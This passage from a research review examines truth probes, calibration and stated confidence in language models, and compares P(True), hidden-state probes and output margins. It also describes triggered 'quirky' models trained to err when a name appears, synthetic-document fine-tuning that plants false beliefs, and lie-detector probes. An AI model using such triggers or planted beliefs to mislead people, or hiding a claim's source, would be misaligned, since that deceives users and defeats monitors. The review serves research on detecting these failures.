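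(Token entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens.)

The two entropy measures are weak baselines because they can't detect confident errors. P(True) is a fairer baseline, but its scores for the GPT-2 models mean little because models that small can hardly follow a request to judge an answer. The evidence in favor of hidden states therefore comes mainly from Mistral and Qwen2.

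Cho and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.64 for Qwen2's P(True) in their main comparison, but 0.48 in the text and an appendix. The lower figure comes from a run that used one prompt template on 500 items from each of four datasets. They don't explain the difference, which is much larger than chance would produce with that many items. They interpret the lower figure as a sign that a model's confidence is inversely related to truth on misconceptions. But 0.48 is within sampling error of 0.5, and 0.64 indicates a positive relationship. The safer conclusion is that P(True) ranked these answers poorly in both runs.

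On ordinary questions, P(True) did nearly as well as the hidden states. The table compares it with a simple classifier that measures whether a hidden state is closer to the average for correct answers or for incorrect ones:

| AUROC, Qwen2 7B | P(True) | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.477 | 0.929 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 0.952 | 0.967 |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 0.931 | 0.963 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.925 | 0.914 |

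The researchers call P(True) "well-calibrated" on the ordinary questions, but these figures measure only ranking, not calibration. The researchers attribute the gap on TruthfulQA to the model's high confidence in the popular error, which is reflected in anything computed from its output. Theory predicts this for a model whose probabilities follow the share of texts that repeat a claim.

### Whether the probe detects truth or wording

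Unlike P(True), the classifier was trained on labelled TruthfulQA answers. With only ten labelled answers, its AUROC for Qwen2 was 0.64, no better than the higher figure for P(True). It rose to 0.78 with 25 labels and 0.91 with 400. The classifier may have learned a truth direction from the labels, or it may have learned what correct TruthfulQA answers look like.

Cho and colleagues ruled out length as the explanation, since a probe that used only the answer's length scored 0.54. They also tested paraphrases, but these only added an opening such as "The answer is:" or "Simply put," to the original answer, so any revealing words in it, such as "No", were still there. Their probe scored 0.926 on such versions of answers to new questions.

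The most important control missing from the study is a classifier that uses only the answer text. Namjoo and colleagues' classifier, which used six features of the wording, labelled 68.9% of TruthfulQA answers correctly. If its scores for true and false answers follow normal curves of equal width, that accuracy corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.76.

Wording probably explains much of GPT-2's success on TruthfulQA. With the same method on each dataset, its AUROC was 0.77 on TruthfulQA but only 0.63 on SciQ and 0.61 on CommonsenseQA. It would be odd for such a small model to know more about popular misconceptions than about school science. In another test, it scored 0.98 on HaluEval, a collection of correct and hallucinated answers, which is also hard to attribute to knowledge.

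The models with at least a billion parameters scored 0.91 to 0.97, higher than the score from six features of the wording. But a hidden state can encode many more than six features, so it isn't clear how much of the models' score comes from wording. Testing the probes on the 476 pairs that Namjoo and colleagues selected to remove these cues would help to answer this.

### Transfer, steering and erasure

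Probes trained only on TruthfulQA transferred poorly. Across eight models, their average AUROC on SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER was between 0.39 and 0.66. On HaluEval it was between 0.18 and 0.47 for the six models with results, so these probes ranked most pairs backwards. A probe would transfer poorly if it relied on the wording of TruthfulQA answers or treated popularity as a sign of falsehood. The results also fit the researchers' explanation that each dataset has a real signal for correctness, but in a different direction.

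Training on several datasets together raised the average to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five post-trained models, while the GPT-2 models stayed between 0.50 and 0.56. These averages cover only the three ordinary datasets, so they don't show whether a probe trained on ordinary questions can detect misconceptions. That would be the better test of whether the probe tracks truth or popular belief.

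To test whether the direction also affects what a model writes, the researchers added it to Qwen2's hidden states at one layer while the model answered 617 new TruthfulQA questions. Pushing towards "incorrect" raised the error rate from 56% to 61%, and pushing towards "correct" lowered it to 52%. Random directions made almost no difference. Across six models, the total effect ranged from 2.8 to 10.0 percentage points. It was smallest in Gemma 2 2B, where a control direction changed the error rate by 4.5 points, more than the 2.8-point effect of the direction being tested.

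A program graded these answers by counting the words they shared with the correct and incorrect reference answers. If the push merely made a model more likely to begin with "No", its score could still improve. The experiment therefore shows that the direction influences the answers, but not that it does so by changing what the model treats as true.

In another experiment, Cho and colleagues erased the direction from the hidden states of five models and trained new probes on what remained. The AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.51, about chance, so the erased part contained the information that a linear probe had been using. They also tried a second method, which removes one predictive direction at a time. After 32 removals, the AUROC was still 0.72 to 0.75 in the three larger models. The researchers measured only the probes' performance after erasure, so the results don't show whether the models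 need the information.

All the probe scores so far are for answers the researchers supplied. When Qwen2 chose its own answers to CommonsenseQA questions, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.957 to 0.688. The researchers also tested its free-form answers to TruthfulQA, but their two grading methods disagreed too often to give a usable result. The study therefore doesn't show whether a probe would detect the error when a model itself names Sydney as Australia's capital.

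### A verdict lost at the threshold

A model's written answer can leave out information that is easy to read from its output probabilities. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) describe an extreme case in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* They gave Qwen3 0.6B, a small post-trained model, lists of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed from each. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and a single change had made the other half invalid. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

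The researchers then looked at the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities. The margin is the difference between the logits $z$ for the two answers, and it determines their relative probability:

$$m = z_{\text{YES}} - z_{\text{NO}}, \qquad \frac{P(\text{YES})}{P(\text{YES})+P(\text{NO})} = \sigma(m)$$

The model chooses YES whenever the margin $m$ is above 0, so it answered YES in all 1,200 cases. The margin still tended to be higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, with an AUROC of 0.887. A probe reached an AUROC of 0.964 on types of argument that it had not seen in training.

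Like Model B at the start of this report, the model ranked the statements well but rated all of them as probably true, so it needed a higher threshold. Villuri and colleagues fitted a threshold of about 2.93, equivalent to a probability of 0.95. It raised accuracy from 50.0% to 81.0% on arguments not used for fitting. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well, because half the conclusions were valid.

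Adding four worked examples to the prompt had a similar effect, moving the average margin from 4.6 standard deviations above 0 to almost exactly 0 and raising accuracy to 81.9%. The ranking changed much less. Across 90 combinations of model, wording and answer labels, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from 0. The base version of the model also answered YES almost every time, so post-training didn't create the problem.

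Larger models from the same family had almost no hidden information left to find:

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy of margin with fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8-billion-parameter model gave worse written answers than the 4-billion-parameter model, partly because 113 of its answers contained neither YES nor NO. Its margin still indicated the right answer in most cases.

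Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe together to diagnose why a model's answers are uninformative:

- Miscalibration: the margin ranks the statements well but has the wrong threshold. Moving the threshold repairs the answers.
- Concealment: a probe ranks the statements well but the margin does not. Recovering the verdict requires access to the hidden states.
- Absence: neither ranks them well, so a linear probe has nothing to recover.

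The small model's failure was mostly miscalibration, with a little concealment. There was a case of absence in a different task, where the model had to judge where an ant would end up after a series of moves on a grid. On long paths, the AUROC was 0.54 for the margin and 0.58 for the probe. On short paths, which the model could partly follow, they were 0.59 and 0.70.

By this scheme, the TruthfulQA result of Cho and colleagues looks like concealment, because P(True) ranks answers poorly and moving a threshold can't fix that. But a better prompt might improve the ranking, and the probe's lead may partly come from wording, so both possibilities need to be ruled out before diagnosing concealment.

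Villuri and colleagues show that visible features of a text can be misleading. When models wrote their own conclusions, ten such features, including length and whether the text looked complete, predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the features reached an AUROC of 0.95 under a strict grading standard, compared with 0.82 for the hidden states. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot without a probe. Even in the YES/NO task, a probe reached 0.82 without the premises, compared with 0.96 with them, so many answers could evidently be predicted from the conclusions alone.

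These tasks are synthetic and contain no popular errors. A model has to judge whether a conclusion follows, and it has probably not seen the wrong answer repeated in thousands of texts. The finding that the output contains nearly everything a probe can detect may therefore not extend to misconceptions.

### Why probes and outputs disagree

A higher average score for probes doesn't mean that they are right whenever they disagree with the output. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, examined individual disagreements in two older base models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They sorted the cases in which the probe did better into three kinds:

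- Confabulation: the output is confidently wrong, while the probe is uncertain.
- Heterogeneity: the probe and the output each do better on different questions.
- "Deception": the output is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. The researchers take this word from earlier studies and don't claim that the model intends to deceive.

A misconception that a model repeats even though it encodes the correct answer internally would belong in the last group. Such cases were rare on two of the three datasets and common only on CREAK, a collection of true and false claims, where the probes also made many confident errors.

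| Accuracy | GPT2-XL: output | GPT2-XL: probe | GPT-J: output | GPT-J: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 61.8% | 62.9% | 61.8% | 62.5% |
| SciQ | 76.1% | 78.8% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| CREAK | 51.1% | 63.5% | 50.4% | 71.0% |

The models' outputs were close to 50% accurate on CREAK, possibly because the models gave nearly every claim the same verdict, as Qwen3 0.6B did. Liu and colleagues used a single prompt and suspect that a better one would change the CREAK results. They report accuracy but not AUROC, so we can't tell whether a different threshold would have helped.

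The researchers attribute much of the probes' advantage to better calibration. GPT-J's probe was well calibrated on all three datasets, whereas its output was reasonably calibrated only on SciQ. But the probe was trained on labelled examples from each dataset, and GPT-J itself was not. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its output beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but lost by 1.7 on BoolQ.

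Taking a weighted average of the probe's probabilities and the model's output probabilities, with weights chosen on separate examples, raised GPT-J's accuracy on SciQ to 90.5%, so the output must contain some useful information that this linear probe missed.

### Hidden knowledge of obscure facts

Gekhman and colleagues ran a stricter test that compared many answers to the same question. They gave three post-trained models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B) roughly 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Each model generated 1,000 answers to each question, and the researchers added the correct answer if it was missing. They then measured how often each scoring method ranked a correct answer above a wrong one.

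The probe beat every output score for all three models and all four kinds of question. Its average relative lead over the best output score was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. P(True) was always the best output score, so the models recognised correct answers more reliably than they generated them.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. These are Gemma's scores:

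| Answer | Correct? | Probability of answer | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

The answer's probability ranks three of the eight right–wrong pairs correctly, P(True) ranks five correctly, and the probe ranks all eight correctly. The wrong answer "BMW" is attractive because of a strong association, as a misconception is, yet the probe ranks it below both right answers. But the probe gives the correct answer "Volvo" a score of only 0.080, so its scores can't be used as probabilities here.

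For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. This knowledge is therefore hard to use in practice. Choosing the generated answer that the probe scored highest raised average accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. When the researchers added the missing correct answers to the candidates, accuracy rose to 32.0%.

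Villuri and colleagues argue that most of what others call hidden knowledge is already in the output logits, but that doesn't explain these results well. P(True) comes from the logits, and the comparison depends only on how the answers to each question are ranked, so changing the threshold can't close the gap. More prompting or fine-tuning might narrow it, since the probe was again trained on labels and the output scores weren't. The study is also about obscure facts, where most errors are probably guesses rather than misconceptions.

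### Recall or truth

A probe might detect whether a model is recalling something about a subject, rather than whether its answer is true. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that hidden states mainly reflect such recall. For example, a model that gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace is wrong, but its answer comes from a real and frequent association between Obama and the city. If the model gives Portland as the birthplace of an unknown person called Brenda Johnston, it has nothing to recall and is guessing.

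The researchers collected 12,293 answers from each of two models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. To find out how much an answer depended on its subject, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. They called a wrong answer "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

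| AUROC against correct answers | Llama: associated errors | Llama: unassociated errors | Mistral: associated errors | Mistral: unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |

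Both kinds of signal detected guesses but largely missed associated errors. When the researchers trained Llama to refuse questions it had guessed on, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but the same training on associated errors led it to refuse only 33% of new ones.

Misconceptions should resemble associated errors because both tend to concern familiar subjects. Associated errors made up 14% of Llama's answers about the most popular subjects but 1% of its answers about the least popular. If the resemblance holds, a probe should have trouble recognizing "Sydney" as a wrong answer for Australia's capital. Yet Cho and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.92 on TruthfulQA for Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, nearly the same models as in the study of associated errors.

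Differences in the experiments may explain much of this conflict. Cheang and colleagues tested answers the models generated, while Cho and colleagues supplied the answers. When Cho and colleagues switched to a model's own answers on CommonsenseQA, their AUROC of 0.688 was almost the same as the best figure for associated errors. TruthfulQA answers also differ in wording, and an opening "No" can hint at whether an answer is true. The answers in the recall study are mostly names, which lack this cue. Finally, a probe that reads a completed answer can compare the claim with what the model has learned, whereas a probe on the last token of the prompt has to predict whether the coming answer will be right.

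The argument that hidden states reflect recall has weaknesses. The researchers selected associated errors because the model processed them like recalled facts, so some similarity was inevitable. However, they note that other interventions, on the subject's name and the last token, showed the same similarity. Their last-token probe used only the final layer, while other studies found the signal strongest in the middle layers of large models. An AUROC of 0.69 is also consistent with a weak signal for truth. In the Volvo example, the wrong answer came from a strong association, but the probe still ranked it correctly.

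The high TruthfulQA scores are good evidence that hidden states distinguish correct answers from misconceptions when the answers are supplied, but much weaker evidence that a probe would catch a misconception as a model generates it. Cheang and colleagues did not test P(True) on associated errors, so it is unclear whether asking the model about its answer would catch more of them.

### Good calibration with weak ranking

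Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that large base models were well calibrated on TruthfulQA, which seems to contradict the poor P(True) results of Cho and colleagues. Three differences between the studies could explain the conflict, but this is an inference that neither study tests.

The 2022 models were given all the answer options together, so they could compare the claims and perhaps pick up clues from the wording. Cho and colleagues applied P(True) to one answer at a time.

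Calibration also generally improved with model size in the 2022 study, whose largest model had 52 billion parameters. The four models with P(True) results in the newer study have at most about 7 billion. The two larger models of these four are also post-trained, which tends to damage calibration, while the 2022 result is for base models.

Finally, the 2022 study measured calibration, while the newer one measured ranking. Suppose a model gives half the answers a probability of 0.6 and the other half 0.4, and 60% of the first group and 40% of the second are true. Its ECE is 0, but its AUROC is only 0.60, which lies between the two figures for Qwen2's P(True). Researchers could separate these three explanations by giving one model the same questions with and without visible options and reporting both ECE and AUROC for each format.

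## Experiments that plant false beliefs or assign false roles

When a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia, it is hard to check how often its training text made that claim, how often the text corrected it, or what the model would have answered had it not seen the claim. Researchers can avoid this problem by creating the falsehood themselves. Some train a model on text that asserts a false claim, and others have it play a character who would make the claim. They then know what the model answered beforehand, which texts introduced the error, and when the model should repeat it.

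### Models trained to err for "Bob"

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly when the name was "Alice". They used eight base models and 12 sets of two-choice questions, which gave 96 "quirky" models. When the name is "Bob", models trained on addition problems accept a sum whose first digit is one too high. Models trained on geography questions take the largest city in a region for its capital, the same mistake as choosing Sydney as Australia's capital.

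The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. With Alice, the right answer and the answer the model is about to give are the same, so a probe could learn either. With Bob they differ. The researchers scored each probe by the share of a performance gap that it recovered:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}$$

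The floor comes from a probe trained on Bob's wrong labels in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling from a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's. The best method, logistic regression on the hidden states for both possible answers, recovered 89% of the gap between them. When trained on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest, it recovered 75%, with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.53 for the floor and 0.87 for the ceiling.

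Probes on middle layers were the most reliable. In later layers, some probes followed the model's output instead of the truth. The label-free method CCS recovered 54% when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on Alice's and Bob's questions together. The 15% figure is more relevant to misconceptions, because a researcher who doesn't know where a model errs can't remove the errors from the training set.

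Each quirky model still had to give the right answer for Alice, so it had to keep that answer available. The results are good evidence that a probe can recover an answer the model has learned not to give in some contexts. If a model had learned only the popular error, a probe would have no correct answer to recover.

The capitals task, which most resembles a misconception, gave no usable result. Its floor was 0.89 and its ceiling 0.93, which left a gap of only 0.04 to recover. Mallen and colleagues say that the models had trouble learning this error. Bob's rule may also agree with the truth for many cities, since most are neither the largest in their region nor its capital.

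They also tried to detect Bob's prompts without any examples of errors, by measuring how unusual the probes' outputs across all layers were compared with those for Alice's easy questions. The best versions reached an AUROC of 0.95. But most also reached between 0.74 and 0.90 on capitals, where the models had barely learned to make errors, so these methods may have been partly detecting the name itself.

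### Facts planted with synthetic documents

To plant a belief that holds whoever is asking, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used synthetic document fine-tuning. They described a world in which a false claim is true, and had a language model write 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles and textbook pages. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. They did this for 24 claims of four kinds:

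| Kind of claim | Example | Withstood challenge? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | usually |
| Event before it ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | usually |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | usually |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | often not |

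The researchers measured belief partly by checking whether a model used the claim when the prompt didn't mention it. One model was taught that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers then asked it to write code for a smart oven and to estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. They also pressured the models, for example by telling them they had just been fine-tuned on something false, or by having another model argue against the claim for four turns.

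Most of the planted beliefs passed both kinds of test. Models also used the claim when it was put in the prompt, but often abandoned it when challenged. Editing individual associations in the weights did poorly throughout. The gravity model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

More reasoning did not help the models recover. A Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters kept expressing its planted beliefs however long it reasoned, up to about 1,200 tokens. In one case its reasoning mentioned that 350°F is common advice for cakes but ended with 450°F, as though the correct temperature were the popular error.

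### Whether probes marked the planted facts as true

Slocum and colleagues trained a truth probe on 200 general-knowledge questions and applied it to pairs of statements, one stating the planted claim and the other the fact it replaced. They counted a success only if the probe classified the planted claim as true and the original fact as false. The success rate was high for most claims other than the egregious ones.

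It was also high when the false claim was only in the prompt, even though those models often abandoned the claim when challenged. A probe's output can therefore reflect what a model is treating as true for the moment, so a single reading doesn't show how firmly the model holds the belief.

In a stricter test, the researchers checked whether any direction in the hidden states could reveal the planted falsehoods. They planted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 unplanted facts. For each of the 60 topics, they trained a probe on correct labels for the other 59 and tested it on the one left out. The probes detected most of the false facts, but missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

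Even when the probe detected a planted claim, it is unclear whether the model disbelieved it. The synthetic documents used to teach the claim contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe relied partly on features for how normal a text seems, so it may have responded to the documents' style.

### False facts in the prompt

Synthetic document fine-tuning needs a new training run for each set of facts. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model that would believe any fact placed in a marked part of its prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on documents about thousands of false facts, placing the relevant fact between markers before each document. They then tested the model on new facts.

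Their main measure, the belief rate, is the share of replies that act on the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions about new facts, it rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. The original model sometimes went along with a fact too, but it almost always said where the fact came from, so few of those replies counted.

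The researchers also used a Jacobian lens, which translates a hidden state into the words it makes more likely, and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. In the original model, these words appeared far more strongly when the prompt contained false facts than when it was empty. In the trained model, they appeared no more strongly with false facts than with true ones. The original model had to process replies written by the trained model because it would not have written them itself, and that mismatch may explain some of the difference.

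The belief is weaker than one planted by a separate training run. The model gave up the belief more often when a user pushed back twice. It also did worse on events that happened after its training data ended and on false claims from two public datasets, where the rate rose from about 0.16 after 100 training facts to about 0.6 after 4,000. A 27-billion-parameter model acted on about 90% of new facts, but at most 20% of its replies did so without citing the prompt.

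Sutradhar and Roger raised the belief rate further with reinforcement learning that rewarded replies for using the fact and not mentioning the prompt. As they acknowledge, this trains directly on what they measure, so the model may have learned to hide the source without believing the fact any more than before.

They also chose the training settings so that the model would accept a false fact only between the markers. The same weights can therefore lead a model to accept a claim in one prompt and reject it in another, which makes it harder to say that a model has a single belief about the claim.

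### Playing historical characters

A model that plays Aristotle will say that the Sun orbits the Earth. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether such a role also changes how the model represents the claim. They used 15 characters: ten historical people and five general types from particular periods. For each one, they wrote 120 false claims the character would have believed, such as that an invisible aether carries light, and 120 the character would have rejected.

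They put the probe's scores on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. They also had the model assert a claim, then asked whether it was sure, and tested whether it used the claim in later reasoning. The table shows the results of three kinds of training on Llama 3.3 70B:

| Training | Change in probe score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
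|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Open Character Training teaches a model a character's voice and outlook from a short written description, then trains it on self-descriptions written in that character. Emergent misalignment is a side effect in which a model trained on bad examples from one subject, here medical advice, also behaves badly on others. The emergent misalignment row covers different claims, including denials of historical atrocities, so it is only roughly comparable.

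Role-play through a prompt alone changed the model's replies much more than its internal representation. The model identified itself as the character every time, but the probe's scores changed little. Deeper character training raised the scores of falsehoods the character believed and made the model deny modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than before.

After the model was trained on the 300 answers, the claims that people once believed scored 0.43 on the probe. Training had raised their score by only 0.05, so they must have started near 0.38, well above the average false statement. Even without role-play, once-popular errors apparently score higher than plain falsehoods. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probe, which they trained on simple facts, may measure something other than truth when applied to plausible errors.

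The small effect of prompting seems to conflict with Slocum and colleagues' finding that a prompt could reverse a probe's classification. A likely reason is that Slocum and colleagues wrote 20 prompts arguing for a specific false fact and kept the most convincing one, whereas a character prompt describes a person and leaves the model to infer that person's beliefs. The statement's position is a less likely reason, because Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they moved it from the user's message to the assistant's reply.

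### Probes for the default belief

In the main version of that experiment, researchers supplied the statements in the user's message. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) instead used 8,916 answers that three models wrote themselves, either as the default assistant or as one of 15 characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther. The paper defines a model's default belief as the answer it gives consistently as the default assistant, tested with five samples per question. A good probe should still detect this belief when the model is playing a character.

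Most of the older probes did well when each answer followed the prompt that had produced it. But in that setup every false answer followed a character prompt and every true one followed the assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed just by detecting which prompt was used. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the same character prompt. They also built a test in which right answers broke a formatting instruction and wrong ones obeyed it. For example, the model was told to answer 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the options were "(13)" and "[11]".

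| AUROC, Llama 3.3 70B | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Right answer breaks instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on plain facts | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| The same facts in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Probe on the reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Probe trained on honest and dishonest chats | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

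On the formatting test, the four older probes in the table ranked the answers in nearly the reverse of the correct order. They had apparently learned to detect whether a statement complies with what a model has been trained or told to do, because true statements usually do.

The new probe's training data include questions with an instruction to answer falsely. For these questions, the false answer is both the one that follows the instruction and the more probable one, so neither property helps the probe find the truth. As von Klinski and colleagues say, the probe's perfect score on the formatting test is unsurprising because they designed the training data to remove this confusion. Its score of 0.976 under character prompts is more informative, and the probe stayed at 0.900 or above on all three models.

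This result supports the view that role-play leaves the ordinary belief readable. However, a probe might be responding to the difference in voice between the two answers, since the assistant cites evidence and expert consensus on the Moon landing while the conspiracy theorist calls the hoax obvious. Other confusions probably remain too. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed the tests for known confusions almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 under the shared character prompt.

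### Reading belief and reading truth

Von Klinski and colleagues discarded every question that the default assistant answered wrongly. That suits their aim of recovering knowledge the model demonstrably has. But on the remaining questions the model's belief always matches the truth, so the high AUROC can't show which of the two the probe detects. Under their definition of a lie, a model that believed Sydney was Australia's capital would be lying if it correctly said "Canberra".

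Planted facts separate the two, and there the probes followed belief. Whether a probe can correct a misconception therefore depends on why the model repeats it:

| Why the model writes "Sydney" | What it treats as true | A belief probe's verdict on "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|
| It is playing a badly informed character | Canberra | false |
| It is imitating how people usually answer | Canberra | false |
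| It has absorbed the error | Sydney | true |

In the last case, the probe can work as intended and still be wrong about Australia. Calibrating it on ordinary facts wouldn't help, since the score for "Sydney" would resemble that of any true statement. Correct labels help only if the hidden states still distinguish the error from a true statement. Slocum and colleagues' stricter probe had correct labels but missed the most plausible claims.

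Mallen and colleagues point out that a probe can be useful without being more accurate than other sources, as long as it makes different errors. Misconceptions that the model absorbed from its training text are the worst case by this standard, because the probe makes the same errors as the people who wrote that text. The correction has to come from a source outside the model, such as an atlas.

The planted facts also help test whether truth probes merely track popular belief. Hardly anyone thinks that cakes bake at 450°F, so a probe that classifies this claim as true is not tracking what people in general believe. But the synthetic documents present the claim as accepted practice, so the model may have learned to treat it as popular as well as true.

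### How far planted beliefs resemble misconceptions

A model learns both planted beliefs and natural misconceptions by predicting the next token in text that repeats them. Slocum and colleagues found that models usually came to believe a planted claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. The variety of the documents had little effect on answers to direct questions but a large effect on whether the model used the claim elsewhere. A popular misconception that appears in jokes, quizzes, films and news stories also has this variety.

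The higher the probability a model assigned to a false answer before training, the more firmly it adopted the claim. That probability explained nearly 60% of the variation on most tests, while the model's own ratings of the claim's plausibility predicted much less. Many misconceptions should therefore be easy to absorb, because a model trained to predict text already assigns them a high probability.

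The main difference between the synthetic documents and real text is that the synthetic documents all agree. Their consistency with the planted story was among the most important factors in getting a model to adopt a claim, and clear repetition also mattered. Real text often refutes the misconceptions it repeats, sometimes in the same sentence. Representing both the error and the correction helps a model predict such text, as the quirky models had to do for Bob and Alice. Models are therefore less likely to absorb well-known misconceptions than these experiments might suggest, and more likely to absorb errors that almost nobody has corrected in writing.

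The experiments provide less evidence about how a model settles such conflicts. Replacing the people and institutions in the documents with famous ones, or removing them altogether, made no clear difference to what the model believed. This seems to count against the idea that models learn truth from the reliability of sources, including the hypothesis that they group truthful writers into a persona. But there were no unreliable documents supporting the opposite claim, so telling sources apart would not have helped the model. An experiment that imitated a misconception more closely would plant both the claim and its refutation, and vary how often each appears and who makes it.

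Planted claims also differ from natural misconceptions in when and how the model learns them. Slocum and colleagues planted their claims by briefly training a finished assistant on documents, half of which concerned a single claim. A natural misconception is spread thinly through all of the original training, so it may leave none of the traces that made many planted claims detectable.

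## Confidence that models state in words and numbers

Chatbot users can't inspect a model's hidden states, and the companies behind the most widely used models often don't release output probabilities. To judge how far to trust an answer, users have only what the model writes about it, such as "95%" or "almost certain".

The confidence a model states may not match the probability it gave its answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that the two behave differently in the same conversations. P(True) separated correct answers from wrong ones well. It hardly changed when the user asked again or agreed, and changed mainly when a competing answer contradicted the model's. Stated confidence changed mostly in one model, Qwen2.5-7B, where it depended on the length of the conversation and not on the evidence.

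The mismatch also appears in hidden states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models encode a well-calibrated estimate of whether they are right along one direction and their stated confidence along another. The cosine similarity between the two directions is below 0.04, about as low as it would typically be for two random directions. Ying and colleagues showed that ordinary cosine similarity can understate what two directions share, but the result suggests that a model's stated confidence may leave out information the model has about its own accuracy.

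Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that when a model reasons before answering, it will give a high token probability to whichever answer its reasoning named, whether or not that answer is correct. They found that for GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, stated confidence was about as well calibrated as token probabilities, and often slightly better.

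### Early studies

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to elementary mathematics problems. GPT-3's strengths in mathematics differ greatly from people's, so it couldn't become well calibrated just by imitating how people express doubt. Its stated confidence was reasonably well calibrated, even on types of problem it had not seen in training.

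Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that assistants could often state well-calibrated confidence without special training. They asked five models for an answer and the probability that it was correct, then compared the calibration of that probability with that of the agreement among ten sampled answers. On TriviaQA, GPT-4's stated probabilities were better calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.024, compared with 0.078 for agreement. This was encouraging because post-training often damages the calibration of output probabilities. The models did about as well when they used phrases from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance", which the researchers converted to numbers using a survey of 123 people.

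*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) found that models' stated confidence is often too high, although calibration tends to improve as models become more capable, according to the summary in *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

### Frontier models in 2026

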